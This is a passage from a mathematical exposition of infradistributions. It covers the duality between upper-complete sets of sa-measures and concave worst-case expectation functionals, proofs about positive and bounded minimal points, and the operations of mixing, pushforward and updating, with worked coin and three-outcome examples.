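F\*(m) = sup over f of m(f) − F(f) = sup over f of m(f) + h(−f).

As f runs through all continuous functions, so does g = −f. Substituting g turns m(f) into −m(g), so

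F\*(m) = sup over g of h(g) − m(g).

H is therefore the region on or above the graph of F\*. Functions with values outside [0,1] contribute −∞ to the supremum, so we can ignore them.

The minus sign inside h(−f) is easy to overlook. Without it, the function −h(f) is still convex, but its conjugate at m is the supremum of m(f) + h(f), which equals F\*(−m). A set built from that conjugate would contain the negative of every measure it should contain.

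We can also rewrite the condition on b as m(f) + b ≥ h(f) for every f. Each pair (m,b) defines an affine functional, f ↦ m(f) + b, with slope m and value b at the zero payoff. By the Riesz theorem, every continuous affine functional has this form for exactly one pair. So H consists of the continuous affine functionals that lie on or above h. A point of H is minimal when no other affine functional lies between it and h on the payoffs with values in [0,1].

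For a fixed payoff function f, the pairs (m,b) satisfying m(f) + b ≥ h(f) form a half-space, and H is the intersection of these half-spaces over all f. H may touch each bounding hyperplane m(f) + b = h(f) but not cross it.

In the coin example, with a probability of heads between 0.3 and 0.6, a payoff function is a point in a square with corners (0,0), (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1). The functional h is linear on each side of the diagonal f(H) = f(T), so for any m the greatest value of h(f) − m(f) occurs at a corner. The values of h at the four corners are 0, 1, 0.3 and 0.4. If m puts weight u on heads and v on tails, the condition for (m,b) to be in H is

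b ≥ max{ 0, 1 − u − v, 0.3 − u, 0.4 − v }.

If the probability of heads is in the permitted range, the maximum is 0. If it is 0.7, then u = 0.7 and v = 0.3, and the maximum is 0.1. So H contains this measure too, with the constant 0.1.

Under the maxmin rule, a bias of 0.7 would have an infinite penalty. Here the penalty is finite because payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The average payoff at bias 0.7 is then never more than 0.1 below the worst case over the permitted range, so adding a constant of 0.1 is enough to keep the extra measure from lowering that worst case. When utilities are bounded, several penalties represent the same variational preferences, and the conjugate is the smallest of them.

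### A bent line

On a space with one outcome, a payoff function is a number t between 0 and 1, and the affine functionals are straight lines mt + b. Let

h(t) = min{ 2t, (1+t)/2 },

which is the worst-case expectation of the two points (2,0) and (1/2,1/2). For a given slope m, the least permitted b is the greatest value of h(t) − mt. Since h consists of two straight pieces that meet at t = 1/3, this greatest value occurs at t = 0, 1/3 or 1, where h(t) − mt equals 0, (2−m)/3 and 1−m respectively. The least b is the largest of the three:

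- 1 − m if m ≤ 1/2,
- (2 − m)/3 if m is between 1/2 and 2,
- 0 if m ≥ 2.

This is the same bent line that bounded the upper completion of the two points when we built it by adding copies of the wedge.

As before, the minimal points are those with m between 1/2 and 2. Their lines all pass through the corner of the graph of h, at t = 1/3 and height 2/3, and differ only in slope. The corner of the graph corresponds to a straight segment in the boundary of H, and the straight pieces of the graph, 2t and (1+t)/2, correspond to the segment's endpoints, (2,0) and (1/2,1/2).

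### Proof of the round trip

Let H be an infradistribution, h the functional computed from it, and H′ the set that Theorem 5 constructs from h. Since h(f) is the infimum of m(f) + b over all (m,b) in H, every pair in H satisfies m(f) + b ≥ h(f) for every f, so H′ contains H. For the other inclusion, suppose (m,b) is outside H. Since H is closed, convex and upper-complete, Hahn–Banach separation gives a payoff function f with values in [0,1] such that m(f) + b < h(f). So (m,b) is outside H′ too, and therefore H′ = H.

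Now start with a functional h and construct H from it. For each signed measure m, the lowest permitted constant is F\*(m), so the worst-case expectation over H is

E_H(f) = inf over m of m(f) + F\*(m) = − sup over m of [ m(−f) − F\*(m) ] = −F\*\*(−f).

By the Fenchel–Moreau theorem F\*\* = F, and therefore E_H(f) = −F(−f) = h(f).

The theorem applies because F is convex, proper and lower semicontinuous. F is convex because h is concave. It is proper because it is finite at the zero function and h never takes the value +∞. For lower semicontinuity, the set where F is at most any given number must be closed. This holds because F is continuous on the closed set of functions with values between −1 and 0 and equals +∞ everywhere else.

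The recovery of h can fail if h is not continuous. On the one-point space, let h(0) = 0 and h(t) = 1 for every t > 0. This function is concave, monotone and normalized. But a line that is at least 1 for every positive t is also at least 1 at t = 0, so every pair in H has b ≥ 1. The recovered functional is therefore the constant 1, which differs from h at 0.

Converting the set H to the functional h, or h to H, and back again recovers the original under only a few conditions. H must be nonempty, closed, convex and upper-complete. h must be concave, continuous on the functions with values in [0,1], and equal to −∞ on all other functions. Appel and Kosoy used this several times in later proofs, first establishing the correspondence and then checking the remaining conditions on whichever side was easier.

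### Matching the conditions

Concavity is the only property of h that requires no condition on the set H. Each map f ↦ m(f) + b is affine, and an infimum of affine functions is always concave. For example, the set containing only the points (2,0) and (1/2,1/2) is neither convex nor upper-complete, but its worst-case expectation is still concave. Closure and convexity are needed to recover H from h, although Appel and Kosoy describe concavity as coming from the convexity of H. In the other direction, from h to H, closure and convexity hold automatically because the formula in Theorem 5 defines H as an intersection of closed half-spaces.

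Upper completeness of H corresponds to h being −∞ on functions that take values outside [0,1]. Suppose H is upper complete and f(x) > 1 at some point x. Since (−δₓ,1) is an sa-measure, adding c·(−δₓ,1) to any point of H gives another point of H for every c ≥ 0. This changes the value at f by c(1 − f(x)), which decreases without bound as c grows, so h(f) = −∞. If instead f(x) < 0, adding c·(δₓ,0) changes the value by c·f(x), with the same result. Conversely, if h is −∞ on all functions that take values outside [0,1], a pair is in H if it satisfies the inequalities for functions with values in [0,1]. Adding an sa-measure to the pair never lowers its value at such a function, so the sum also satisfies the inequalities and is in H.

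Assigning −∞ to functions with values outside [0, 1] affects which pairs belong to H. If we instead extended the coin's h to all payoffs by the same minimum of two averages, the pair with bias 0.7 and constant 0.1 would no longer belong to H. For a ticket that pays 10 on tails, that pair gives a value of 3.1, which is below the worst case of 4 over the permitted range.

Monotonicity corresponds to the condition that no minimal point has a negative part. E_H(f) is the infimum over the minimal points alone. If they are all a-measures, raising f cannot lower any of their values, so it cannot lower the infimum. Monotonicity can fail when a minimal point has a negative part. On the one-point space, the points (4,0) and (−1,2) give the functional min{4t, 2−t}, where t is the payoff. The upper completion of the segment between them meets every other condition for an infradistribution, but (−1,2)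 is a minimal point with a negative part. The functional's value is 1.6 at t = 0.4 but only 1 at t = 1, so a person who used it would prefer the smaller payoff.

The condition concerns only the minimal points. Because H is upper complete, it must contain pairs with negative weights, such as a point of H plus (−δₓ,1). Keeping only the a-measures in H would not change any worst-case expectation, because the minimal points would remain. But H would then no longer contain every affine functional above h, and the conjugate formula would need an extra clause to exclude signed measures.

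In the direction from h to H, monotonicity also ensures that H consists of sa-measures. Since h(0) = 0, monotonicity gives h(f) ≥ 0 for every payoff function f with values in [0,1]. Every pair (m, b) in H therefore satisfies m(f) + b ≥ h(f) ≥ 0 for all such f, which is the condition for an sa-measure. H is not empty, because h(f) ≤ h(1) = 1 for all such f and so the pair (0,1) belongs to H.

The smallest bound on the masses of the minimal points equals the smallest Lipschitz constant of h. In the bent-line example both are 2. If m is an ordinary measure of mass λ, changing f by at most d everywhere changes m(f) + b by at most λd. So if no minimal point has mass above L, the infimum changes by at most Ld. The converse, that if h has Lipschitz constant L then no minimal point has mass above L, is much harder to prove, as is the claim that a monotone h yields minimal points without negative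 parts.

Appel and Kosoy first stated the bounded condition as a requirement that all minimal points lie in some compact set. A bound on the masses is enough to ensure this, without a separate bound on the constants, because an infradistribution's minimal points never have constants above 1. If b > 1 and m is an ordinary measure, then (m,b) is the sum of (0,1), which is in H, and the nonzero a-measure (m, b−1), so it is not minimal.

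Normalization is a simple condition on the minimal points. A pair has value b at the zero payoff and λ + b at the constant payoff 1. So h(0) = 0 requires the constants b to come arbitrarily close to 0, and h(1) = 1 requires the lowest value of λ + b to be 1. In the bent-line example, (2,0) meets the first requirement and (1/2,1/2) meets the second.

A set that meets all the conditions except normalization is an inframeasure. To normalize it, one subtracts E_H(0) from every constant and then divides both the measure and the constant by E_H(1) − E_H(0). On the functional side, h(f) becomes

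(h(f) − h(0)) / (h(1) − h(0)),

much as one rescales a utility function so that its worst value is 0 and its best is 1. The procedure fails only if h(0) = h(1). Since h is monotone, it is then constant, and the set has a single minimal point of the form (0,b). Under such a belief nothing that the decision-maker does can improve her worst case. Appel and Kosoy compare this to conditioning on an event of probability zero.

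### A functional with unbounded masses

Uniform continuity is stated identically on both sides of the theorem, so this part of the correspondence needs no proof. It is weaker than the Lipschitz condition, as the function h(t) = √t on the one-point space shows. This function is concave and increases from 0 to 1. It is uniformly continuous because |√s − √t| ≤ √|s − t|, but it is not Lipschitz because its slope 1/(2√t) grows without limit as t approaches 0.

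For a given m, the least b is the greatest value of √t − mt on the interval from 0 to 1. If m ≥ 1/2, the maximum is at t = 1/(4m²), and its value is

1/(2m) − 1/(4m) = 1/(4m).

If m < 1/2, the expression is still increasing at t = 1, so its maximum is 1 − m. The boundary of H therefore descends at 45 degrees to (1/2, 1/2) and then follows the curve b = 1/(4m), which approaches the horizontal axis without reaching it.

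The minimal points are the pairs (m, 1/(4m)) with m ≥ 1/2. Each corresponds to a tangent to the graph of √t, and steeper tangents touch the graph closer to t = 0. Points on the 45-degree part are not minimal, since each is (1/2,1/2) plus a multiple of the sa-measure (−1,1). H is an infradistribution but not a bounded one, because the masses of its minimal points have no upper bound.

To recover h(t) from H, we take the infimum over m of mt + 1/(4m), the value of a minimal point at t. For t > 0, the lowest value is √t, reached at m = 1/(2√t), where both terms equal √t/2. At t = 0, the value is 1/(4m), which tends to 0 as m grows but never reaches it. So h(0) = 0 although no pair in H has the constant 0, which is why the definition of h needs an infimum and not a minimum.

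Very large masses are needed only for payoffs close to 0, and even there they make little difference. If we allow only masses up to some L ≥ 1/2, the functional equals √t for t ≥ 1/(4L²). For smaller t it equals Lt + 1/(4L), which exceeds √t by at most 1/(4L).

Similarly, for every infradistribution and every ε > 0, there is an L such that the a-measures in H with mass at most L give every worst-case expectation to within ε. The proof uses the lowest function with Lipschitz constant L that lies on or above h. Because h is uniformly continuous, this function is within ε of h when L is large enough. Every affine functional above this function is also above h and so belongs to H, and the difficult half of Theorem 5 shows that those corresponding to this function's minimal points have mass at most L. Conversely, if for every ε > 0 functionals with bounded masses approximate h to within ε, then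 h is a uniform limit of Lipschitz functions and is therefore uniformly continuous.

Appel and Kosoy preferred the weaker condition because limits preserve it. They define the distance between two infradistributions as the greatest difference between their expectations of any payoff function with values in [0,1]. If a sequence of infradistributions is Cauchy in this distance, its functionals converge to a limit that is also concave, monotone, normalized and uniformly continuous, and is therefore an infradistribution. Bounded infradistributions can converge to an unbounded one. For example, for L = 1, 2, 3, …, the functional min{√t, Lt} has Lipschitz constant L and differs from √t by at most 1/(4L), so the sequence converges to √t, which has no Lipschitz constant.

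## The difficult half of the proof: positive and bounded minimal points

By the Fenchel–Moreau theorem, the set H constructed from a functional h has h as its worst-case expectation. Theorem 5 also states that the measures in the minimal points of H have no negative part if h is monotone, and have mass at most L if h has Lipschitz constant L. Appel, who wrote up the proof, called the proofs of these two claims the "lesser nightmare" and the "greater nightmare".

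We still have to show that no minimal pair in H has negative weights or a very large mass. Fenchel–Moreau doesn't help here because it concerns H as a whole, and upper completion always adds pairs of both kinds to H.

Each pair (m,b) in H is an affine functional φ(f) = m(f) + b on or above h. (Payoff functions in this section have values in [0,1].) To show that it is not minimal, we need a different affine functional ψ between the two:

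h(f) ≤ ψ(f) ≤ φ(f) for every payoff function f.

Let us say that such a ψ undercuts φ.

### The lowest value of a signed measure

The proof of positivity uses the same lemma as the definition of sa-measures. For every finite signed measure m, the infimum of m(f) over payoff functions f is m⁻(1). This holds because payoff functions can approximate the indicator function of the region where m is negative. Continuous functions are dense among the functions integrable against |m| = m⁺ − m⁻, and cutting one off at 0 and 1 never moves it further from the indicator.

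There may be no payoff function that reaches the infimum. On the interval from 0 to 1, let m spread weight 1 evenly and put weight −1 at the point 0. A function that falls linearly from 1 at the point 0 to zero at the point w, and stays at zero after that, has integral w/2 − 1 with respect to m. This approaches −1 as w shrinks. To reach −1, a function would have to equal 1 at the point 0 and have ordinary integral zero over the interval, which no continuous payoff function can do.

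By the lemma, φ is monotone exactly when m has no negative part. If m has a negative part, then m(g) < 0 for some payoff function g, and adding g to a payoff lowers φ.

### Removing a negative part

Suppose φ lies above h and its measure m has a negative part. Let

ψ(f) = m⁺(f) + b + m⁻(1).

This drops the negative weights and lowers the constant by their total size. Because (m,b) is an sa-measure, the new constant is nonnegative, so ψ is an a-measure.

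ψ lies below φ because the difference φ(f) − ψ(f) is m⁻(f) − m⁻(1), which is at least 0 when f ≤ 1. Showing that ψ lies above h takes more work, and it is here that monotonicity comes in. Given ε > 0, use the lemma to choose a payoff function g with m(g) < m⁻(1) + ε. Let s be the larger of f and g at each point. Since s ≤ f + g, we have m⁺(s) ≤ m⁺(f) + m⁺(g). Since s ≥ g, we have m⁻(s) ≤ m⁻(g). Adding these gives

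φ(s) ≤ m⁺(f) + m(g) + b < ψ(f) + ε.

But φ(s) ≥ h(s) because φ lies above h, and h(s) ≥ h(f) because h is monotone. So ψ(f) + ε > h(f) for every ε > 0, and therefore ψ(f) ≥ h(f). The proof uses the maximum of f and g instead of their sum because the sum can exceed 1, and h is −∞ at functions that do.

On the one-point space, the pair (−1,2) is the line 2 − t. Removing its negative weight gives (0,1), the constant line 1, which is below 2 − t for t < 1. If h is monotone and normalized, this constant line still lies on or above h, so (−1,2) is not minimal. For the non-monotone functional min{4t, 2−t}, the constant line 1 crosses the graph, so (−1,2) can be minimal.

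The functional ψ need not be minimal. For the coin whose probability of heads is between 0.3 and 0.6, H contains the pair with weight 0.8 on heads, −0.2 on tails and constant 0.6. The formula replaces it with the pair with weight 0.8 on heads, 0 on tails and constant 0.4. The ordinary probability measure with weights 0.6 and 0.4 lies below that new pair. The proof still works, because it only has to show that the original pair was not minimal. The proof also doesn't use continuity of h, so it covers infradistributions with unbounded masses too.

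### Why an affine functional can be too steep

If h were defined and Lipschitz on a whole vector space, bounding the masses would be easy. *Primal-Dual Rates and Certificates* (2016) proves that a convex function on n-dimensional space has Lipschitz constant L exactly when its conjugate is infinite at every slope of size greater than L. An affine function with such a slope would eventually cross the graph of an L-Lipschitz function.

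Here the graph stops before that can happen. *Lipschitz Continuity of Convex Functions* (Nguyen and Khanh, 2019) gives the example of a function that is 0 from 0 to 1 and +∞ elsewhere. The function is constant where it is finite, yet lines of every negative slope support it at 0 and lines of every positive slope support it at 1. Similarly, the line 3t lies above the functional h(t) = min{2t, (1+t)/2} and touches it at t = 0, although h has Lipschitz constant 2.

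An a-measure φ with mass λ > L can touch h only at the edge of the set of payoff functions, where the payoff is 0 somewhere. Suppose φ touched h at a payoff function whose values are all at least d > 0. Lowering that function by d everywhere would lower φ by λd but h by at most Ld. This would put φ below h, which contradicts φ ≥ h.

Unlike the case of negative weights, there is no formula for undercutting such a φ. Scaling the measure down to mass L can fail. For the coin, where L = 1, let φ have weight 0.3 on heads, 0.9 on tails and constant 0. Dividing both weights by 1.2 gives 0.25 and 0.75, so the heads ticket is worth 0.25, less than the 0.3 that h assigns to it. The excess mass of 0.2 has to come entirely from tails. Appel and Kosoy instead obtain ψ from a separation theorem.

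### Separating the graph of h from two open sets

Suppose φ has mass λ > L and touches h at the payoff function f\*. Let d(f,g) be the greatest difference between f and g. We define three sets of points (f,c), where f is a continuous function and c is a height.

- G contains the points on or below the graph of h, so f is a payoff function and c ≤ h(f).
- U contains the points above φ, with c > φ(f), for functions f whose values lie strictly between 0 and 1.
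- V contains the points with c > h(f\*) + L·d(f,f\*), where f may be any continuous function. It is an open cone of slope L whose tip is the point where φ touches h.

We want an affine functional ψ whose graph lies on or above G and on or below both U and V. Lying on or above G gives ψ ≥ h. Lying on or below U gives ψ ≤ φ at payoffs strictly between 0 and 1, and by continuity at all payoffs. If the graph also passes through the tip of V, lying on or below V limits the slope of ψ to at most L in every direction.

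G is convex because h is concave. U and V are convex and open, but their union need not be convex. Hahn–Banach can separate two disjoint convex sets if one of them is open, so Appel and Kosoy take the convex hull of the union, which is again open, and show that it doesn't meet G.

Each point of the hull is a mixture p(f,c) + (1−p)(f′,c′), where (f,c) is in U and (f′,c′) is in V. If the mixed function pf + (1−p)f′ is not a payoff function, the point is not in G. If it is a payoff function, we can reach the point in two steps.

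Mixing (f,c) with the tip instead of with (f′,c′) gives the payoff function q = pf + (1−p)f\* at the height pc + (1−p)φ(f\*). If p > 0, this height is above φ(q), because c > φ(f) and φ is affine, and so it is above h(q). Replacing the tip with (f′,c′) then moves the payoff function a distance of (1−p)·d(f′,f\*) and raises the height by at least L times that distance. Since h rises by at most L times the distance, the point stays above the graph of h. If p = 0, the starting point is the tip, which lies on the graph, but the height then rises by strictly more than h can.

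Hahn–Banach now gives a hyperplane separating G from the hull. It isn't vertical, because both G and V have points above the zero payoff, so it is the graph of an affine functional ψ. The hyperplane must pass through the tip, which belongs to G and is a limit of points of V. So ψ lies between h and φ and has slope at most L. Raising a payoff by a constant d raises φ by λd, more than ψ can rise, so the two functionals differ and φ is not minimal.

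For h(t) = min{2t, (1+t)/2} and φ(t) = 3t, the tip is at the origin and V is the region above 2|t|. A line through the origin must have a slope of at least 2 to stay above h and at most 2 to stay out of V, so ψ(t) = 2t. Thus (3,0) is (2,0) plus the sa-measure (1,0).

In this example U lies inside V and has no effect, but the coin shows why the proof needs U. The functional with weights 0.3 and 0.9 touches h at the heads ticket. So does the functional with weight 0.1 on heads, 0.8 on tails and constant 0.2, which lies above h and has a mass of only 0.9. But its value at the zero payoff is 0.2, where φ has the value 0, so it does not lie below φ. Once we also require ψ ≤ φ, the only functional left is the one with weights 0.3 and 0.7 and constant 0.

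In both examples, φ splits into a part of mass at most L and an sa-measure that is zero at f\*. This agrees with a general theorem of Nguyen and Khanh that if a convex function has Lipschitz constant L on its domain, every supporting slope is the sum of a slope of size at most L and a normal to the domain. A normal at f\* is a signed measure n with n(g) ≤ n(f\*) for every payoff function g. The pair (−n, n(f\*)) is therefore never negative on payoff functions, so it is an sa-measure. The extra steepness allowed at the edge of the domain therefore corresponds to the sa-measures that upper completion adds.

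### Minimal points that never touch the graph

The separation argument starts from a payoff function f\* where φ touches h. Appel and Kosoy reasoned that a minimal φ must touch h somewhere, since otherwise one could lower its constant. Their reasoning holds when X is finite, because the payoff functions then form a compact set and φ − h has a smallest value. When X is infinite, φ − h can come arbitrarily close to 0 without reaching it.

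For a concrete case, let X be the interval from 0 to 1, and let s be the step function that equals 1/3 on the left half and 2/3 on the right half. Define

h(f) = 1 − 2 ∫ max(s − f, 0) dx.

This functional is concave and monotone, with h(0) = 0, h(1) = 1 and Lipschitz constant 2. Let φ be the uniform probability measure with constant 1/2. A short calculation gives

φ(f) − h(f) = ∫ |f − s| dx.

The difference is positive for every continuous f because s jumps, but it can be made arbitrarily small by choosing an f that rises steeply from 1/3 to 2/3 near the middle. So φ(f) never equals h(f), but the constant in φ cannot be lowered.

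φ is also minimal. A nonzero sa-measure (m\*,b\*) has a value of at least (m\*⁺(1) + b\*)/3, a fixed positive number, at every payoff function with values between 1/3 and 2/3. Subtracting it from φ would therefore give a value below h at one of those steep functions. The mass of φ is 1, under the limit of 2, so this example doesn't contradict the theorem, but the proof needs another argument when X is infinite.

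Two standard results supply one. The first is a way to extend h beyond payoffs in [0,1] without making it steeper, which Nguyen and Khanh state for convex functions and credit to Hiriart-Urruty. For a concave h the extension is

k(f) = the supremum over payoff functions g of h(g) − L·d(f,g),

where f may be any continuous function. It is concave, has Lipschitz constant L everywhere, and equals h on payoff functions.

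The other result is the sandwich theorem, which *Applications of Convex Analysis within Mathematics* (Aragón Artacho, Borwein and colleagues, 2013) derives from Fenchel's duality theorem. If a convex function is nowhere below a concave one, and one of them is continuous at some point where both are finite, then a continuous affine function fits between them. The theorem can fail without some such condition. In the paper's example, the convex function is −√(−x) for x ≤ 0 and +∞ for x > 0, and the concave function is √x for x ≥ 0 and −∞ for x < 0. The two graphs meet at 0 with infinite slope, so no line fits between them.

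To bound the masses, take the concave function to be k and the convex function to be φ on payoff functions and +∞ elsewhere. The convex function is nowhere below k because φ ≥ h. Since k is also continuous everywhere, the sandwich theorem gives an affine functional ψ with k ≤ ψ everywhere and ψ ≤ φ on payoff functions. The slope of ψ is at most L, because k falls at a rate of at most L along any line, and a steeper ψ would drop below k far enough out. If φ is minimal, ψ cannot be smaller than φ at any payoff function, so the two are equal there and φ has mass at most L. This proof works whether or not φ touches h, and it does not need the sets U and V.

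### The Lipschitz constant is the greatest mass

The easy converse, which is part of Theorem 4, is that an infimum of affine functionals with masses of at most L has Lipschitz constant at most L. So the smallest Lipschitz constant of h is the supremum of the masses of the minimal points. For the bent line, the point (2,0) attains this supremum.

Sometimes no minimal point has a mass equal to the Lipschitz constant. Let X consist of the points 0 and 1/n for n = 1, 2, 3, …, and let h(f) be the lowest of f(0) and the values (2 − 1/n)·f(1/n). The pairs with weight 2 − 1/n at the point 1/n and constant 0 are all minimal, and they converge to the pair with weight 2 at the point 0. This limit belongs to H but is not minimal, because H also contains the smaller pair with weight 1 at the point 0. The Lipschitz constant of h is 2, but every minimal point has a mass below 2.

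## Mixing, pushforward and updating by formula

Because the set and the functional determine each other, one can define an operation on beliefs in whichever form is easier. Appel and Kosoy start with the functional, where mixing, pushforward and updating each take one line. They then guess the matching operation on sets and compute the worst-case expectations of the resulting set. If these equal the values of the new functional, the guess is correct up to closure, convex hull and upper completion, since sets with the same worst-case expectations have the same standard representative. Payoffs in this section still have values in [0,1].

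### Mixing beliefs with known odds

Suppose a person has several beliefs h₁, h₂, … about X and gives them probabilities w₁, w₂, … that add up to 1. Her value for a payoff is the average of its values under the separate beliefs:

h(f) = w₁h₁(f) + w₂h₂(f) + …

The natural guess for the sets H₁, H₂, … is to pick one pair from each and average the pairs with the same weights. The mixture set consists of all such averages, and its worst-case expectation is the lowest value of

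w₁(m₁(f) + b₁) + w₂(m₂(f) + b₂) + …

The pair picked from one set doesn't restrict the pair picked from another, so we can minimize each term separately and get w₁h₁(f) + w₂h₂(f) + …, as we should.

For example, suppose she thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or to be the one with a bias between 0.3 and 0.6. Averaging 0.5 with each bias in the range gives biases from 0.4 to 0.55. By the formula, the heads ticket is worth the average of 0.5 and 0.3, which is 0.4, and the tails ticket is worth the average of 0.5 and 0.4, which is 0.45. These two values imply the same range. If she could not assign odds to the two possibilities, she would have to allow every bias from 0.3 to 0.6.

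An average of concave, monotone and normalized functionals has the same three properties. It is also uniformly continuous, even when the average is over infinitely many functionals, because all but a small part of the weight lies on finitely many of them. The rest have little effect on the average because their values lie between 0 and 1.

The Lipschitz condition can fail, however. On the one-point space, let hᵢ(t) = min{2ⁱt, 1} with weight 1/2ⁱ, for i = 1, 2, …. Each hᵢ has Lipschitz constant 2ⁱ. The mixture equals (n+1)/2ⁿ at t = 1/2ⁿ, so its average slope between 0 and that point is n+1, which is unbounded as n grows. To rule this out, Appel and Kosoy require the weighted average of the Lipschitz constants to be finite.

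### Pushforward along a continuous map

A belief about X implies a belief about anything that depends on the outcome. Let r be a continuous map from X to another compact metric space Y. A payoff function f on Y gives a payoff function f∘r on X, which pays f(r(x)) at x. The pushforward of h along r is

(r∗h)(f) = h(f∘r).

To push forward the set H, we can try replacing each pair (m, b) with (r∗m, b), where r∗m gives each subset of Y the weight that m gives to its preimage under r. The integral of f against r∗m is m(f∘r), so (r∗m, b) has the same value at f as (m, b) has at f∘r. Taking the infimum over H gives h(f∘r).

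Suppose a belief about three outcomes, a, b and c, allows two distributions, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). Let r send a to "win" and both b and c to "lose". The distributions become (0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.9), so a ticket that pays 1 on "win" is worth 0.1 and one that pays 1 on "lose" is worth 0.5. The original functional gives the same values to tickets on a and on "b or c".

Composition with r preserves order: if f ≥ f′ everywhere, then f∘r ≥ f′∘r everywhere. It also preserves mixtures and constants, and it never increases the greatest difference between two payoff functions. So r∗h, like h, is concave, monotone, normalized and uniformly continuous, and its Lipschitz constant is no larger than that of h.

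The moved set may not be upper-complete. Suppose Y contains a third result, "draw", that r never produces. Then no moved measure puts weight on "draw". But adding weight there never lowers a value, so the standard set must contain pairs with weight on "draw".

If r reaches every point of Y, the moved set is already upper-complete. To prove this, we show that every sa-measure on Y comes from an sa-measure on X. In the example, we can move any weight on "lose" back to b. In general, we choose for each y some x with r(x) = y and move the weight at y to that x. The choice must depend measurably on y, and Appel and Kosoy use the Kuratowski–Ryll-Nardzewski selection theorem to show that such a choice exists.

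### Mixing and pushforward commute

It makes no difference whether one mixes beliefs first and then pushes the mixture forward, or pushes each belief forward and then mixes. The proof on functionals takes two lines:

(r∗(Σ wᵢhᵢ))(f) = (Σ wᵢhᵢ)(f∘r) = Σ wᵢhᵢ(f∘r)

= Σ wᵢ(r∗hᵢ)(f) = (Σ wᵢ(r∗hᵢ))(f).

By the duality, the corresponding infradistributions are equal as sets too.

A direct proof on sets would start from the linearity of pushforward, by which the pushforward of an average of pairs is the average of their pushforwards. It would also have to deal with completion, because one side completes the set after mixing and the other completes each set before mixing. A typical point on the second side is an average of terms (r∗mᵢ, bᵢ) + Pᵢ, where each Pᵢ is an sa-measure on Y. The proof would have to write this average as the pushforward of a single averaged pair plus a single sa-measure and,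 with infinitely many components, show that both sums converge. It would also have to check that the sets on both sides are closed, convex and upper-complete.

### Updating on an event

Let L be the function that is 1 on an event and 0 elsewhere. After observing the event, a person wants to value payoffs that depend only on outcomes inside it. But h applies only to payoffs defined on all of X, so she has to specify a payoff g for the outcomes outside the event. The function Lf + (1−L)g equals f inside the event and g outside it. We take its value under h and normalize, as for any inframeasure:

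h(f | L, g) = ( h(Lf + (1−L)g) − h((1−L)g) ) / ( h(L + (1−L)g) − h((1−L)g) ).

The denominator D is how much her worst-case expectation rises when the payoff inside the event goes from worst to best, with the payoff outside fixed at g. When g = 0, D is h(L), the lowest probability the belief allows for the event. If D = 0, the update is undefined.

For an ordinary probability measure μ, linearity lets us split off μ((1−L)g), which then cancels. This leaves μ(Lf)/μ(L), the usual conditional expectation, so g has no effect. For a concave h we can't split the value this way, so the choice of g generally matters.

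The formula implies dynamic consistency. With L and g fixed, the updated value of f is h(Lf + (1−L)g) minus a constant, divided by a positive constant. So the person ranks payoffs inside the event in the same order as she did before the observation, when she expected to receive g outside it.

The function L has to be continuous because h applies only to continuous payoffs. When X is finite, the indicator function of every event is continuous. In the space of infinite bit strings, so is the indicator of any event such as "the string begins with 0110", but many events in an interval have discontinuous indicators. Appel and Kosoy therefore allow any continuous L with values in [0,1], where L(x) is the probability that outcome x would produce the observation. They derive this case, which uses the same formula, by adding a coordinate that records whether the observation occurred and then updating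 on it.

On sets, the update sends each pair (m,b) to

(1/D) · ( L·m, b + m((1−L)g) − h((1−L)g) ),

where L·m is m with its weight at each x multiplied by L(x). The value that m assigns to g outside the event moves into the constant. At a payoff function f, the new pair has the value (m(Lf + (1−L)g) + b − h((1−L)g))/D, and the infimum over H is the formula for the functional.

### The three outcomes again

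Take the two distributions (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), and suppose the person observes "a or b". We want the value of a ticket that pays 1 on a and nothing on b.

With g = 0, the numerator is the lowest probability of a, which is 0.1. The denominator is the lowest probability of "a or b", which is the smaller of 0.8 and 0.4, so the ticket is worth 0.1/0.4 = 0.25.

With g = 1, she would receive 1 if c occurred. The payoff (1, 0, 1) averages 0.7 under both distributions, and the lowest average of the payoff (0, 0, 1) is 0.2. The denominator is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the ticket is worth (0.7 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.625.

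We can also carry the two distributions through the set formula for g = 1. Both start with the constant 0.

- The first has weights 0.5 and 0.3 inside the event, which become 0.625 and 0.375. Its new constant is (0.2 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.
- The second has weights 0.1 and 0.3 inside the event, which become 0.125 and 0.375. Its new constant is (0.6 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.5.

So the update has turned an ordinary probability distribution into a pair with mass 0.5 and constant 0.5. The mass is half that of the other pair because the second distribution gave the observation probability 0.4, while the first gave it 0.8. The constant is positive because the second distribution gave a higher probability than the first to c, where she would have received 1.

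The ticket has the value 0.625 under both pairs. For any payoff function f, the second pair's value exceeds the first's by 0.5(1 − f(a)), which is never negative when payoffs are at most 1. The second pair is therefore the first plus an sa-measure, and the updated belief is the distribution (0.625, 0.375). Applying Bayes' rule to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) alone gives the same distribution.

With g = 0, the weights become (1.25, 0.75) and (0.25, 0.75), both with the constant 0, and now the first pair is redundant. This leaves the Bayesian update of the second distribution, even though it predicted the observation less well. The reason is that setting g = 0 means assuming the worst payoff outside the event, so a distribution that gives the event a low probability has a low expected payoff. Appel and Kosoy later argued that g = 1 is the more sensible choice for someone who doesn't care what happens outside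 the event.

For an intermediate g, both pairs can affect the expectation. With g = 0.5, D is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. The first distribution becomes a pair with weights 5/6 and 1/2 and constant 0, and the second becomes a pair with weights 1/6 and 1/2 and constant 1/3. The first pair has the lower value when f(a) < 1/2 and the second when f(a) > 1/2, so both are minimal points. Their masses are 4/3 and 2/3, so the updated belief is no longer a set of probability distributions. The ticket on a is worth 0.5 after the update.

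### Updating a mixture

Let h be a mixture of beliefs hᵢ with weights wᵢ, and let Dᵢ be the denominator in the update of hᵢ. Multiplying the update formula for hᵢ by its denominator gives

hᵢ(Lf + (1−L)g) − hᵢ((1−L)g) = Dᵢ · hᵢ(f | L, g).

The numerator in the update of h is the weighted average of the left-hand sides, so it equals Σ wᵢDᵢ · hᵢ(f | L, g). Setting f = 1 gives the denominator, Σ wᵢDᵢ. Therefore

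h(f | L, g) = Σ wᵢDᵢ · hᵢ(f | L, g) / Σ wᵢDᵢ.

This is Appel and Kosoy's Theorem 6. Updating a mixture means updating each component and multiplying its weight by its own denominator Dᵢ. If the components are ordinary probability measures, Dᵢ is the probability the i-th measure assigns to the observation, and the theorem is Bayes' rule for hypotheses.

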